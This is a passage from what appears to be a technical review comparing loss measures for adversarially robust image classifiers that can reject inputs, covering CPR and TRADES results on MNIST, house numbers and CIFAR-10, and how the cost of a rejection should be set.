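CPR may still reject many slightly changed images, even though its loss stays at 43.3% for every step loss tested, up to 1.6/255. An image 2/255 from a boundary needs a change of only about 0.6/255 to be rejected. But an attacker with a limit of 8/255 could also push that image far enough across the boundary to get an accepted wrong label, so it already counts as an error. Measuring whether tiny changes could shut down a service would require a separate count of all the images that those changes can get rejected, like the 99.3% found for MNIST.

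If every rejection at perturbation sizes up to 8/255 counts as an error, CPR with adversarial training has a loss of at least 55.6%, higher than the 52.4% for the same network without rejection.

### Results on MNIST and house numbers

On house numbers at 8/255, TRADES with CPR had a strict error of 38.0%, compared with 47.1% for TRADES with a confidence threshold. At 16/255, the figures were 81.3% and 87.4%.

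On MNIST, the choice of loss changes the winner. The table gives the total robust loss at 0.3.

| Loss | TRADES, confidence threshold | TRADES, CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Step, $\alpha_0 = 0$ | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Ramp, $t = 4$ | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Ramp, $t = 3$ | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Ramp, $t = 2$ | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Ramp, $t = 1$ | 9.5% | 29.2% |

Most digits are easy to label even after large changes, and CPR rejects many that the base network would have labelled correctly. In the theory, this is the case where rejection isn't worthwhile. Chen and colleagues mention the loss at $t = 2$ as the only exception to CPR's lead, but in their appendix CPR is also behind at $t = 1$ and $t = 3$.

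At a perturbation size of 0.4, larger than the size used in training, the confidence thresholds failed on every digit, while TRADES with CPR had a strict error of 13.3%. CPR's advantage on MNIST is therefore greatest when attacks are larger than the developer expected.

### Who should set the loss

The people whom rejections affect are best placed to set the loss, and a developer may not know who they will be. Some of the effects are easy to estimate. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after a rejection, a moderator could look at the image, a login system could require further proof of identity, or a car could come to a safe stop. An operator could compare the effects of each response with those of a wrong label.

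But a moderator's time costs the same whether the attacker changed the image by 1/255 or 8/255, so based on these prices alone, the loss for rejection would be constant. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) uses a constant loss between 0 and 0.5. With two labels, a random guess is wrong half the time, so rejecting at a loss above 0.5 is never better than guessing.

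Chen and colleagues argue that the loss for rejection should fall as the perturbation grows, because slightly changed images should be easy to label, while rejection may be the best choice for heavily changed ones. Small changes also often occur without an attacker, through compression and camera noise, so a system that rejects them is more likely to inconvenience ordinary users. Measuring these everyday changes could help decide up to what perturbation size rejection should incur the full loss.

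Choosing the perturbation size at which the loss for rejection should reach zero is harder. In an experiment in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed perturbations of 4/255 and above most of the time, and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. But people can notice that an image has been altered and still know what it shows, so studies of when they start to mislabel images would be more useful. CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart that a perfect classifier is possible for perturbations up to about 27/255, so a loss that reaches zero at 8/255 reflects the limits of current networks more than those of the data.

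The rejection loss at perturbation size zero is also debatable. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so a false rejection counts as much as a wrong label, although they argue that abstaining is often much safer in a self-driving car. Their definition allows a lower value. If we halve all the ramp's rejection losses in the invented example, A's loss falls from 72.5% to 56.3%, and A beats B.

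### How recent work measures rejection

Work from 2026 has mostly measured rejection in other ways. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) measure how often a network is wrong as they vary the share of inputs it accepts. They found that several adversarial training methods raise robust accuracy but make the network worse at assigning high uncertainty to its mistakes, so rejecting inputs with a confidence threshold catches fewer of them. But their measure doesn't depend on how small a perturbation was enough to cause a rejection, and the AutoAttack images they tested weren't designed to evade rejection.

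Zhang and colleagues report how many attacks their detectors catch, how many of these they can certify, and how many unperturbed images the detectors reject. The detectors reject an image when the top label's lead over the others is too small relative to the network's estimated sensitivity to changes. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unperturbed images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider false rejections acceptable where missed attacks do more harm. If rejecting an unperturbed image counted as a loss of 1, the first system's total robust loss would be at least 93.6%, worse than that of a classifier that gives every image the same one of the ten labels.
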